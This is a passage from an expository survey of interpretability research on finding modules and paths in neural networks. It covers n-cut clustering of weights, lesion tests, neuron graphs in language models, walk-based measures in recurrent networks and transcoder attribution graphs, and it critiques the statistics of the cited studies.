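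The table shows some of the results, averaged over five networks of each kind. The last column gives the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles.

| Network | Training | Pruned? | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | plain | no | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits | plain | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits | dropout | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
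| MLP, digits | L2 | yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| MLP, digits | L1 | yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | plain | yes | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | L2 | no | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout and L2 | no | 8.36 | 8.25 | 1 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout and L2 | yes | 6.14 | 7.99 | 4 of 5 |

MLPs trained plainly or with dropout always passed. Most of the small convolutional networks failed, and the VGGs rarely passed unless they had both dropout and pruning. Filan and colleagues also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles.

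The differences from shuffled networks were statistically clear but small. For VGG-16, one of the ImageNet networks, the n-cut was 7.80, against 8.21 for its shuffled versions. Dividing by 12 shows that about 65 per cent of the edge strength attached to a typical group leads out of it, compared with 68 per cent after shuffling. For ResNet-50, the n-cut was 4.125, against 4.185 after shuffling. The groups are slightly better separated than chance would produce, but they are far from self-contained.

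The very low n-cut of the shuffled L1 networks is probably an artefact. An L1 penalty pushes most weights close to zero, so shuffling can leave small groups of neurons almost cut off from the rest, which lowers the n-cut. A few networks trained with L2 had near-zero scores for a similar reason. Filan and colleagues judged that these scores did not reflect most of the network and retrained until the n-cut was clearly above zero, so the L2 results for MLPs exclude some of the lowest scores.

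Nearly all the pruned MLPs had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles with 4, 7 or 10 groups, as they had with 12, but none did with two groups.

### Tasks with separable halves

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they made images of two narrowed digits side by side. In one version, the two digits always belonged to the same class and the network had to name it, so either half of the image was enough. In the other, the digits were random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. It could do this by processing the halves separately and combining the results at the end.

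The pruned networks trained on sums had an average n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffles, and all five passed the test. Those trained on matching digits averaged 8.92, compared with 9.04 for their shuffles, and three of five passed. With clothing images, the networks trained on sums had a higher n-cut than those trained on matching images, 8.64 against 8.45, but were further below their own shuffles. The pattern was weaker in convolutional networks that received images in two input channels. Without pruning, four of the ten convolutional networks trained on sums passed, and none of those trained on matching images did. With pruning, none passed.

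These results are some evidence that separable tasks encourage clusters, but they do not show that a network split into a left half and a right half, because Filan and colleagues still divided it into 12 groups. Filan and colleagues also found evidence against the idea when they trained networks on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines, where the networks had to count the lines. If separate regions handled the two kinds of image, the n-cut should have been lower than for either kind alone, but it was 7.96, between the 7.36 for lines and the 8.88 for digits.

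Clusters can also form when a task has no natural parts. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning their n-cut matched that of their shuffles. With 3,000 images and longer training, networks without dropout memorised every label. Their n-cut fell to 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffles, a gap at least as large as the one for real digits. The training procedure therefore creates clusters only when the network learns something, even if it only memorises random labels.

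The starting weights also affect how clusterable a trained network is. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags before training. They multiplied weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, then trained as usual. After pruning, the n-cut for digits was 5.75 instead of 8.88, while test accuracy was 98.3 per cent instead of 98.4. Two networks can therefore do the same task about equally well and differ greatly in how clusterable they are.

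### Sign and scale

The graph uses absolute values, so it cannot show whether the members of a group work together or against each other. This may matter little for finding which neurons interact, since suppression is also an interaction.

Scale is a more serious problem than sign, because rescaling a ReLU neuron, which leaves the network's function unchanged, can change the groups themselves. Suppose *b* and *d* are ReLU neurons that feed two outputs, *e* and *f*, in the same pattern as before. Now multiply *b*'s incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10:

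| Edge | Original strength | After rescaling *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a*–*b* | 0.9 | 9 |
| *c*–*b* | 0.2 | 2 |
| *a*–*d* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *c*–*d* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *b*–*e* | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| *b*–*f* | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| *d*–*e* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *d*–*f* | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the original graph, the best division is {*a*, *b*, *e*} and {*c*, *d*, *f*}, with an n-cut of 0.30. These groups are the two nearly separate pathways through the network. The rescaling leaves the network's output the same for every input, but it raises the n-cut of this division to 0.53. The best division is now {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*, *e*, *f*}, at 0.38, so the method no longer finds the pathways.

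Filan and colleagues accounted for this symmetry when they trained some networks with a penalty on high n-cuts. After each step, they rescaled every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias had a fixed overall size. Otherwise, the network could have lowered its n-cut by rescaling without becoming more modular. They describe this correction only for those networks. Shuffling doesn't fully solve the problem, because the shuffled copies keep the same arbitrary scales but scatter them over different neurons.

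### Lesions and optimised images

To test whether the groups do separate jobs, Hod and colleagues clustered networks in the same way, into 16 groups for the smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. They then split each group by layer, because different layers tend to represent different things. They compared each single-layer group with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

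They first tested the groups with lesions, setting all the weights into and out of a group to zero to remove it from the network. The resulting drop in test accuracy measures the group's importance. They also recorded the drop for each class of image and subtracted the smallest drop from the largest. A large difference would suggest that the group helps mainly with certain classes.

The other test used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to activate chosen neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate a whole group, the neurons in that group probably respond to related features. Hod and colleagues also fed each optimised image through the network. If the network confidently assigned it to a single class, they took this as a sign that the group was specific to that class.

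Two numbers summarise each comparison. The Fisher statistic uses ranks. Suppose a group and its 19 random sets are ranked by the damage their removal does. The group's percentile *p* runs from 0.025 if it does the most damage to 0.975 if it does the least. For *n* groups,

Fisher statistic = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*_i

If the groups are no different from random sets, every rank is equally likely and the statistic is 0.98 on average. A group ranked first contributes 3.69 and one ranked last contributes 0.03, so a few very important groups can raise the statistic a lot.

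The effect measure uses the size of the damage. If removing a group lowers accuracy by *x*, and removing its random sets lowers accuracy by *μ* on average, then

effect measure = average over groups of 2*x*/(*x* + *μ*)

It equals 1 when every group does exactly as much damage as its random sets do on average.

The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can support opposite conclusions. If half the groups rank first and do twice the average damage of their random sets, while the other half rank last and do no damage, the Fisher statistic is 1.86, far above chance, but the effect measure is (1.33 + 0)/2, or 0.67. Hod and colleagues interpret this combination to mean that the method finds some important groups, but the typical group is not important.

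The example also shows that the effect measure is biased downward. Its groups do exactly as much damage on average as random sets, yet they score well below 1. The score rises more slowly as damage grows, so variation between groups lowers the average score. A value below 1 is therefore weak evidence that the groups are less important than random sets, while a value above 1 is stronger evidence than it seems that they are more important.

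### Important groups that are not tied to a class

The table shows the lesion results for whole networks clustered by their weights and for the same networks clustered by their activations. In the second case, the edge between two neurons is the squared rank correlation of their activations.

| Network | Fisher statistic, weights | Effect measure, weights | Fisher statistic, activations | Effect measure, activations |
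|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 2.13 | 1.123 | 1.46 | 0.883 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.837 | 1.73 | 1.078 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 | 1.40 | 0.926 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 | 1.89 | 1.129 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 | 1.30 | 0.979 |

Every Fisher statistic in the table is significantly above 0.98. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, clustering by weights also gives an effect measure of 1.205, which corresponds to removing a group doing about one and a half times as much damage as removing its random sets. In the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10, unusually many groups were important (1.50), but the effect measure was only 0.682, close to the value in the invented example. Clustering by weights evidently found some important groups there, but also many whose removal did little damage.

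A good n-cut does not reliably predict that a network's groups will matter. The contrast above is consistent with a link to clusterability, since VGG-16 on ImageNet had a lower n-cut than its shuffles, whereas only one of Filan and colleagues' five unpruned VGGs with dropout and L2, the training that Hod and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, passed that test. But ResNet-18 also had a lower n-cut than its shuffles, and its effect measure is just 0.926.

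A group may be important for reasons other than having a separate job. The random sets match each group's size and layer but not its total connection strength, so removing a group of strongly connected neurons might do more damage for that reason alone. Clustering may also put duplicate neurons together. Removing all the copies of a neuron destroys what they compute, while removing a random set usually leaves some copies that can compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads do when a name mover is removed.

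Hod and colleagues give two arguments against duplication as the main explanation. First, clustering by activations should find more duplicates than clustering by weights, but the groups it found were not reliably more important. Second, networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty should contain fewer duplicates, but they still had important groups. The second argument is hard to assess because the paper prints the same results for these networks under lesions and under feature visualisation, so at least one set must be a mistake.

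The groups were generally not specific to a class. For VGG-16, the range of damage across classes gave a Fisher statistic of 0.49, well below chance, so removing a group hurt the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did. Only the two weight-based clusterings of the CIFAR-10 VGGs gave a significant result in the other direction. Feature visualisation also suggested that the groups were not class-specific, since the optimised images rarely led the network to a confident choice of class. In most networks, however, a single image could activate a group more strongly than it could activate a random set of neurons. The groups may therefore respond to related visual features that many classes share.

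Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference between clustering by weights and by activations, though only the activation graph requires running the network on images. The clearest exception was feature visualisation on CIFAR-10, where clustering by activations gave 2.34 and by weights 1.46. That test favours activation clusters, since neurons that vary together should be easier to activate together with one image.

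None of these measurements identifies what a group does. Hod and colleagues say their approach is "not designed to identify the sub-task performed by a group", and they offer it as a way to screen for groups worth studying. They come closest to identifying a sub-task in networks trained to add two digits shown side by side. They made a picture of each first-layer group from the correlations between its neurons and the pixels, and almost every picture emphasised one half of the image. Pictures of random groups did so less. But the experimenters had designed the task to have two halves and knew what to look for. The weight graph also includes the pixels, so first-layer neurons that read the same part of the image tend to end up in the same group.

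### Graphs of language models

More recent work has moved to language models and mostly builds graphs from activity instead of weights. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 passages of text through each of several models. For each passage, they computed how strongly the activity of every pair of neurons in a layer correlated across the passage's tokens. They then trained a probe to estimate from these correlations how well the model had predicted the passage.

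For Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the correlations explained 86 per cent of the variance in this score, compared with 42 per cent for a linear probe on the activations. The comparison is uneven because the correlation probe has many more inputs, since 768 neurons give about 590,000 entries in the correlation matrix. But a probe on only the strongest 1 per cent of correlations still explained more than 60 per cent of the variance. This shows that information about the model's performance is decodable from the functional graph.

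Zheng and colleagues also looked for hubs, the neurons with the strongest total correlations. In five Qwen2.5 models, they set the top 1 per cent of hubs in a middle layer to zero and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy fell by 45 to 70 per cent, more than when they removed the most active neurons. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent. The models depend on the hubs, but zeroing a neuron removes everything it carries as well as its correlations, so the experiment does not show that the pattern of connections itself matters. Zheng and colleagues have not yet examined whether their graphs divide into modules.

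Bhandari, Chen and Gao (*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, 2025) did look for groups, but they put much more knowledge of the tasks into the graph. Their nodes are whole weight matrices in Llama-2 models and a related model, Vicuna. They asked ChatGPT which cognitive skills the questions in 174 multiple-choice datasets require. They then pruned a model separately for each dataset to see which matrices kept most of their weights. A strong edge connects two matrices that matter for the same skills, and a standard algorithm divides the graph into communities.

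The communities had significantly different mixtures of skills, which is close to guaranteed because the matrices were connected through skills. When Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills by the matrices they rely on, the groups did not match established categories such as memory or language.

They also tested the communities by further training only the matrices in the community relevant to a set of skills, and compared this with training the same number of randomly chosen matrices. The community's weights changed more, but accuracy was not clearly better, and training all the matrices worked best. The result counts against strict specialisation, although the test measures where a model can learn a skill, which may differ from where the model already performs that skill.

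*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons and texts together without choosing the skills in advance. Each module consists of some neurons and the texts on which they are most active. The method scores a grouping by multiplying the average activation inside the modules by a term that penalises very small modules. It starts from a rough grouping, moves one neuron at a time to whichever module most improves the score, does the same for the texts, and repeats until nothing moves.

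On Qwen2.5-3B with ten modules, the method scored 20.8, compared with 12.9 for k-means and 0.6 for spectral clustering of the neurons' activations. The method was built to maximise this score, so it should score highest. A more useful advantage over the weight graph is that each group comes with texts that a researcher can read to guess what the neurons do. The guess would still need testing by intervention, because neurons can be active on a topic without contributing to the model's answers.

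### Untrained networks with equally large structures

The null model can be a network with shuffled weights or an untrained network. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, shows how much comparison with an untrained network can matter. The paper studies MLPs with seven or eight hidden neurons that decide which quadrant of the plane a point lies in. It looks for links from a group of neurons to another neuron, rather than edges between pairs of neurons. To test a link, Bleher moves the input along a path that gradually switches the group off and checks whether the other neuron's activation changes.

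In two networks designed by hand, the links that needed the least suppression followed the intended computation. The resulting structures had between 13 and 23 parts, counting the neurons themselves. Trained networks of the same shape gave between 24 and 365 parts. Untrained networks gave up to 419, so the large structures in trained networks may not mean that training creates rich interactions between groups of neurons. With eight hidden neurons, five of 12 untrained structures were larger than the trained structure for the same quadrant, but with seven, all 12 were smaller. Bleher concludes that the size of a structure does not show that the network learned it.

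The networks are far too small to settle what happens in a large model, but comparing trained networks with untrained ones takes little compute and works for any method that builds a graph. The result can differ from that of a comparison with shuffled networks. Filan and colleagues' plainly trained and pruned convolutional networks for digits had an n-cut of 10.46. Their shuffled versions scored 10.03, so the trained arrangement of the weights was less clusterable than a random one. Untrained networks scored 10.90 to 10.95, which on its own would suggest that training produced clusters, but the drop from that value probably came from pruning, which leaves fewer edges to cut.

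## Recurrent networks read through paths of several connections

Clustering by absolute weights misses cancellation between connections, which can hide a very simple function. Suppose inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ pass through the matrix [1 1; 1 −1], which gives two hidden values:

*h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂, *h*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂

They then pass through half of the same matrix:

*y*₁ = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2 = *x*₁, *y*₂ = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/2 = *x*₂

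The network uses every weight, yet each input affects only its own output. The two paths from *x*₁ to *y*₂ have weight products of 1 × 0.5 through *h*₁ and 1 × −0.5 through *h*₂, which add up to zero. Its two paths to *y*₁ each have a product of 0.5, which add up to 1. Clustering can't separate the two channels because the absolute weights within each layer are all equal. Ablation doesn't reveal them either, because removing one hidden unit damages both equally. For example, setting *h*₂ to zero makes both outputs equal to (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2.

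The example uses the same freedom as word embeddings, whose coordinates one can change if the next weights undo the change. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study this freedom in networks of two linear layers in *Not all solutions are created equal*. The hidden layer has so much freedom that they could arrange its activations in the shape of an elephant without affecting performance on the task.

A nonlinear network's weights can still change in many ways without altering its function, though in fewer ways than a linear network's. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues changes that preserve the function exactly, such as duplicating units or adding groups of units that cancel. The mixing example also works in a ReLU network with extra units. Since ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) = *z*, a pair of units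 can carry *x*₁ − *x*₂ whether it is positive or negative.

### Adding up the walks

One way to deal with cancellation is to add up the paths between two units before interpreting them. In graph theory, a walk is a route along connections that may visit the same node more than once. Let *A* be a matrix with a 1 for every connection and a 0 elsewhere. The entry of *A*^k for nodes *p* and *q* then counts the walks of length *k* from *p* to *q*. *Communicability in complex networks* (2007) used this fact to define communicability, a sum over walks of all lengths that gives longer walks less weight:

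communicability = *I* + *A* + *A*²/2! + *A*³/3! + ...

*I* is the identity matrix. The resolvent uses a different discount:

resolvent = *I* + γ*A* + γ²*A*² + ... = (*I* − γ*A*)⁻¹

This sum converges if γ is below 1/λ, where λ is the size of the largest eigenvalue of *A*, roughly the factor by which each further step multiplies the total in the long run. *The Physics of Communicability in Complex Networks* (Estrada, Hatano and Benzi, 2011) defines both measures for graphs whose connections are all positive, so walks can only add to one another. If signed weights replace the ones in *A*, each walk contributes the product of the weights along it, and walks can cancel. In the two-input example, the part of *A*² that links inputs to outputs is the identity matrix, which correctly describes the network.

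In a recurrent network, a walk describes the route a signal takes as the network reads a sequence one step at a time. At each step, the hidden units receive the current input and their own previous values. The network has three weight matrices, one from inputs to hidden units (*W*_in), one among the hidden units (*W*_hid) and one from hidden units to outputs (*W*_out). A signal that arrives two steps before the end passes through *W*_in once, *W*_hid twice and *W*_out once, a walk of length 4.

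Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation in Neural Networks*, tested whether such walks reveal what a trained network has learned. Their networks have 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs, so all the weights fit into one 48 × 48 matrix, *W*. They take the input-to-output block of each power of *W*, meaning the rows for inputs and the columns for outputs. A walk from an input to an output must enter the hidden units, circulate among them and leave, so this block of *W*^k is simply

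*W*_in *W*_hid^(*k*−2) *W*_out

The path measure is the discounted sum of these blocks:

*R* = Σ (0.8/λ)^k *W*_in *W*_hid^(*k*−2) *W*_out, for *k* from 2 to 6

λ is now the largest eigenvalue of *W*. The sum stops at 6 because the sequences have five steps, so even the earliest signal takes a walk of only six connections.

### Four tasks with a known solution

At every step, the networks received 16 noisy signals in four groups of four. The signals in each group shared an underlying value, μ, which stayed fixed through the sequence. Sharma and colleagues trained ten networks on each of four tasks, with an L1 penalty on the hidden weights in all but the multiplication task. For each task, they also derived a 16 × 16 table of how strongly each output should respond to each input. They correlated this table separately with the path measure and the hidden matrix.

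| Task | Correct output for group 3 | Correlation of path measure with solution | Correlation of hidden weights with solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | μ₃ | 0.989 | 0.238 |
| Subtraction | μ₃ − μ₂ | 0.990 | 0.194 |
| Addition | μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃ | 0.935 | 0.098 |
| Multiplication | μ₁μ₂μ₃ | 0.921 | 0.031 |

The standard errors are all about 0.02 or less. Sharma and colleagues conclude that paths of several connections recover the learned structure, but the weights alone do not. They also use the path measure as a training penalty to make a network's paths sparse instead of its weights.

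### Path length shows when a signal counts

One can also read the powers of *W* separately. In a fifth task, the networks again had to average the groups, but the signal was present only at steps 1, 3 and 5, and steps 2 and 4 were pure noise. An input at step 5 reaches the output by a walk of length 2, and each earlier step adds 1 to the length, up to 6 for step 1. A network that ignores the noise should therefore have structured paths at even lengths and none at odd lengths.

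Two hidden units are enough to do this for one signal. Suppose the units swap values at every step, the input enters the first unit, and the output reads only the first unit. With all weights equal to 1 and no nonlinearity, the path strengths are:

| Input arrives at step | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk length | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Path strength | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At the end, the inputs from steps 2 and 4 are in the second unit, which has no connection to the output. The hidden matrix is the same at every step, and the alternation appears only in its powers.

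The trained networks had the same pattern. The four groups appeared clearly at path lengths 2, 4 and 6 and mostly disappeared at 3 and 5, where only weak blocks remained. Sharma and colleagues attribute these blocks to odd-length and even-length paths sharing the same hidden weights. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the odd-length paths in the two-unit example vanish completely, and 16 hidden units are more than enough for four such pairs. The networks may have passed a little of the noise through.

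### Whether the hidden matrix was a fair comparison

The low correlations for the hidden weights are much weaker evidence than they look. The task puts input 3 and output 3 in the same group, but it does not assign hidden unit 3 to that group. Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, note that reordering a recurrent network's hidden units does not change what it computes. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) explains that the rows and columns of the hidden matrix must then be reordered together. This reordering does not affect the path measure, but it can change the hidden matrix's correlation with the solution.

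A short calculation shows how much this matters in the averaging task, whose solution consists of four solid 4 × 4 blocks. Imagine a hidden matrix with exactly the same four blocks, so that the network is perfectly modular, and number its units at random. Of the 64 filled entries, the 16 on the diagonal stay on the diagonal and always match the solution. The other 48 land on random off-diagonal positions, a fifth of which are inside a block, so 9.6 of them match on average. The expected correlation is then

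(25.6/256 − 1/16) / (3/16) = 0.20

The trained networks scored 0.238, about what a perfectly modular hidden matrix would typically score, so this score is not evidence that the hidden weights lack modules. In networks whose units use tanh, an S-shaped function, the signs of the weights are also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes.

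A fairer test would group the hidden units, by clustering or by the inputs each unit responds to most, and then check whether strong hidden connections stay within the groups. It would also compare the result with the same measurement on shuffled weights. The hidden matrix might still do badly on this test, as the cancelling example shows it can, but the published correlations don't show whether it would.

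### A measure that treats the network as linear

The high correlations for the path measure also need some interpretation. Zamora-López and Gilson (2023), in *An integrative dynamical perspective for graph theory*, argue that graph measures assume a model of how signals spread, even when nobody states one. Powers of a matrix describe a system in which every unit passes on a weighted sum of what it receives. If a recurrent network really worked like that, its final output would be

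output = Σ *x*_t *W*_in *W*_hid^(5−*t*) *W*_out, for *t* from 1 to 5

where *x*_t is the input at step *t*. These are the same products that make up the path measure. In the averaging, subtraction and addition tasks, the best possible prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs that treats all five steps alike. A linear network trained to the lowest possible error would therefore have the right table at every walk length, and the path measure would correlate perfectly with the solution, whatever the discount. The measured correlations of 0.935 to 0.990 mainly show that the networks learned their tasks and that their nonlinearity made little difference to the result.

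The solution used for comparison on the multiplication task contains no multiplication, although this should be the hardest test because it is the only task that a linear network cannot do. Sharma and colleagues derived the solution from the average sensitivity of each output to each group's value. The sensitivity of μ₁μ₂ to μ₁ is μ₂, which is positive in some sequences and negative in others and averages zero. Every product drops out in this way, leaving only the response of the first group's output to the first group's input, where the network only has to report μ₁. The correlation of 0.921 means that the measure found this one direct route and little elsewhere, so it does not show how the networks multiply.

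A linear measure can still approximate a nonlinear system well. Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, simulated activity on maps of brain wiring and used about 7 billion combinations of virtual lesions to measure each region's influence on every other. In the human network, communicability explained 88 per cent of the variance in influence, and a version that discounts longer paths more gently explained 90 per cent. Replacing the linear regions with nonlinear (tanh) ones hardly changed the measured influences. But in the mouse and macaque networks, which have directed connections, the gentler version's correlation with influence was only about 0.2. Recurrent networks also have directed connections, so the human results may not carry over to them.

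### Routes without hidden units

Even an accurate path measure shows only which inputs reach which outputs, and after how many steps, because it sums over all the hidden units on the way. In a linear recurrent network, one can mix the hidden units with any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the surrounding weights, and leave every product in the sum unchanged. Two networks that divide the work among their hidden units quite differently can therefore have identical path measures, even though the measure is computed from the weights. Herrmann and colleagues describe a similar limit for methods that feed a network test inputs and record its outputs, which cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different algorithms.

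A researcher has to intervene on the hidden matrix to find out which parts of it a task needs. Dräger did this in small tanh networks in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026). He rewrote each hidden matrix in terms of patterns of activity across the units and one-way couplings between these patterns, then removed groups of couplings without retraining. One network had learned to repeat a stored sequence of plus and minus signs, a task where guessing scores 50 per cent. Removing the couplings among its faster-fading patterns left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing the couplings from these patterns to the longest-lasting ones cut it to 64 per cent.

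Different tasks depended on different couplings. In networks trained to produce sine waves, removing the couplings among the faster-fading patterns raised the squared error from under 1 per cent of the target's variance to about twice that variance. Dräger tested only a few networks on simple tasks, and warns that a coupling may seem unnecessary because the task uses few directions of hidden activity.

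Sharma and colleagues also knew the right answer in advance. For a network with an unknown task, the path measure would give a table of input-output strengths that someone would still have to interpret. In an artificial network, a researcher could get a better table by changing each input slightly and measuring the outputs, because this would include the effect of the nonlinearity. Sharma and colleagues see the path measure's main advantage in biological circuits, where testing every kind of input is impractical. The wiring map would need to include the sign of each connection, because without signs the unwanted paths in the opening example would add up instead of cancelling.

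### Modular tasks without modular weights

Training also produces solutions like the hand-built opening example. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained feedforward networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a separate nonlinear function of one input. A network could keep the four channels apart throughout, or it could mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later, which can be done in far more ways. After ordinary training, the networks mixed the inputs, and their weights had no modules matching the four separate functions.

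The result changed when Qian and colleagues trained the networks with noise in each unit that grew with the size of the unit's activation. They gave the noise a variance proportional to |*h*|^α, where *h* is the activation. With α = 0, the noise is the same size for every unit, and the networks still mixed their inputs. With α = 1, which resembles the Poisson-like firing of real neurons, or α = 2, four separate groups of connections appeared. Noise disrupts the cancellation that unmixing relies on. In the two-input example with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, a 10 per cent error in *h*₂ moves the second output from 0 to −0.05, although the second input has not changed. In a modular network, an error in one channel does not affect the outputs of the others.

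For a single hidden layer, the average squared error that the noise adds to the output is proportional to

Σ (sum of the squared weights leaving unit *j*) × |*h*_j|^α

We can apply this to the two-input example and to an unmixed network that multiplies each input by √2 and then divides the result by √2. The two networks have the same total squared weight in each layer.

| Noise | Mixed, inputs 1 and 0 | Unmixed, inputs 1 and 0 | Mixed, inputs 1 and 1 | Unmixed, inputs 1 and 1 |
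|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| α = 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In this linear case, only α = 1 makes a difference, and it favours the unmixed network only when one input is active at a time. The linear networks that Qian and colleagues trained fit this calculation, becoming modular with α = 1 and one active input per example but not with α = 2. Qian and colleagues showed by simulation and an approximate argument that α = 2 does produce modules in nonlinear networks. They got the same effect without noise by adding the formula, summed over layers, to the training loss.

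Common penalties on the weights did not have this effect. An L2 penalty left the connections dense and mixed, and in a linear network an L1 penalty made them sparse but still not modular. Sharma and colleagues used an L1 penalty on the hidden weights in three of their four main tasks, so a lack of modules there would not be surprising. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights restricts a linear network's hidden layer only up to a rotation. The mixed and unmixed networks in the table differ by a rotation and a reflection, so requiring this robustness would not favor either one.

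When the loss does favour modules, the weights can show where a task combines its inputs. Qian and colleagues changed the task so that two of the four channels had to mix, either before the nonlinear functions or after them. Networks trained with their penalty mixed those channels only in the first layer when the task mixed them before the functions, and only in the last layer when it mixed them after. The number of examples needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of channels.

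Modular weights do not guarantee separate functions either. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built recurrent networks from two modules of 25 units, each of which received one handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise, so the modules needed to exchange only one bit. They varied the share of possible connections between the modules and measured specialisation by probing, ablation and correlation. With about one in nine of these connections present, the modularity score *Q* was 0.4, out of a possible 0.5 for two modules, yet specialisation was weak on all three measures. Specialisation rose sharply only when the modules were almost disconnected.

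## Feature graphs of single prompts in language models

Researchers can also add up paths in a language model by fixing most of its nonlinear parts at their values on one prompt, as in the lookup graph of GPT-2 small. That graph consists of the model's own heads and units, whereas *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses learned features, which are usually easier to interpret. Its attribution graphs show how the features active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the next token.

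### A transcoder in place of the MLPs

The features come from a transcoder, a separate network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its features therefore approximate the MLP's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features describe a layer's activations. Each transcoder feature measures the residual stream along one direction and activates only if the result exceeds a threshold.

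Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer *L* is

*ŷ*_L = Σ *D*_(k→L) *a*_k, for *k* from 1 to *L*

Here *a*_k lists the activations of the features that read at layer *k*, and *D*_(k→L) holds the directions they write at layer *L*. Training requires a lot of unlabelled text and minimises the squared error of these predictions plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero.

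Cross-layer features make the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into layer 1. But the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph omits part of the mechanism.

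The researchers trained transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so they were harder than average. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model.

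### Nodes and edges for one prompt

Errors this large would make a trace unreliable, so the researchers correct them separately for each prompt. They add back the missing part of each MLP output as a constant, and fix the attention patterns and the rescaling at their original values. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

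The graph's nodes are the active features at each token, the token embeddings, the likely output tokens and the constants, which appear as error nodes. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

edge = *a*_s × *w*_(s→t)

where *a*_s is the activation of *s*, and *w*_(s→t) adds up all the linear routes between the two features, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its reading before the threshold. The following invented example shows the edges into a feature that promotes the word "Austin":

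| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Capital feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Football feature | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 3.5 |

An edge measures how much one feature contributes to another's input, which may differ from the effect of ablating the first feature. If the Austin feature has an input of 3.5 and a threshold of 2, removing the Texas feature, whose edge to it is 2.0, lowers the input to 1.5. This is below the threshold, so the Austin feature switches off and its activation falls by 3.5.

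Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same node. In the example, the Texas feature's share is 2.0/3.9, or about 51 per cent. If *A* is the matrix of these shares, the influence of each node on every other is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + ...

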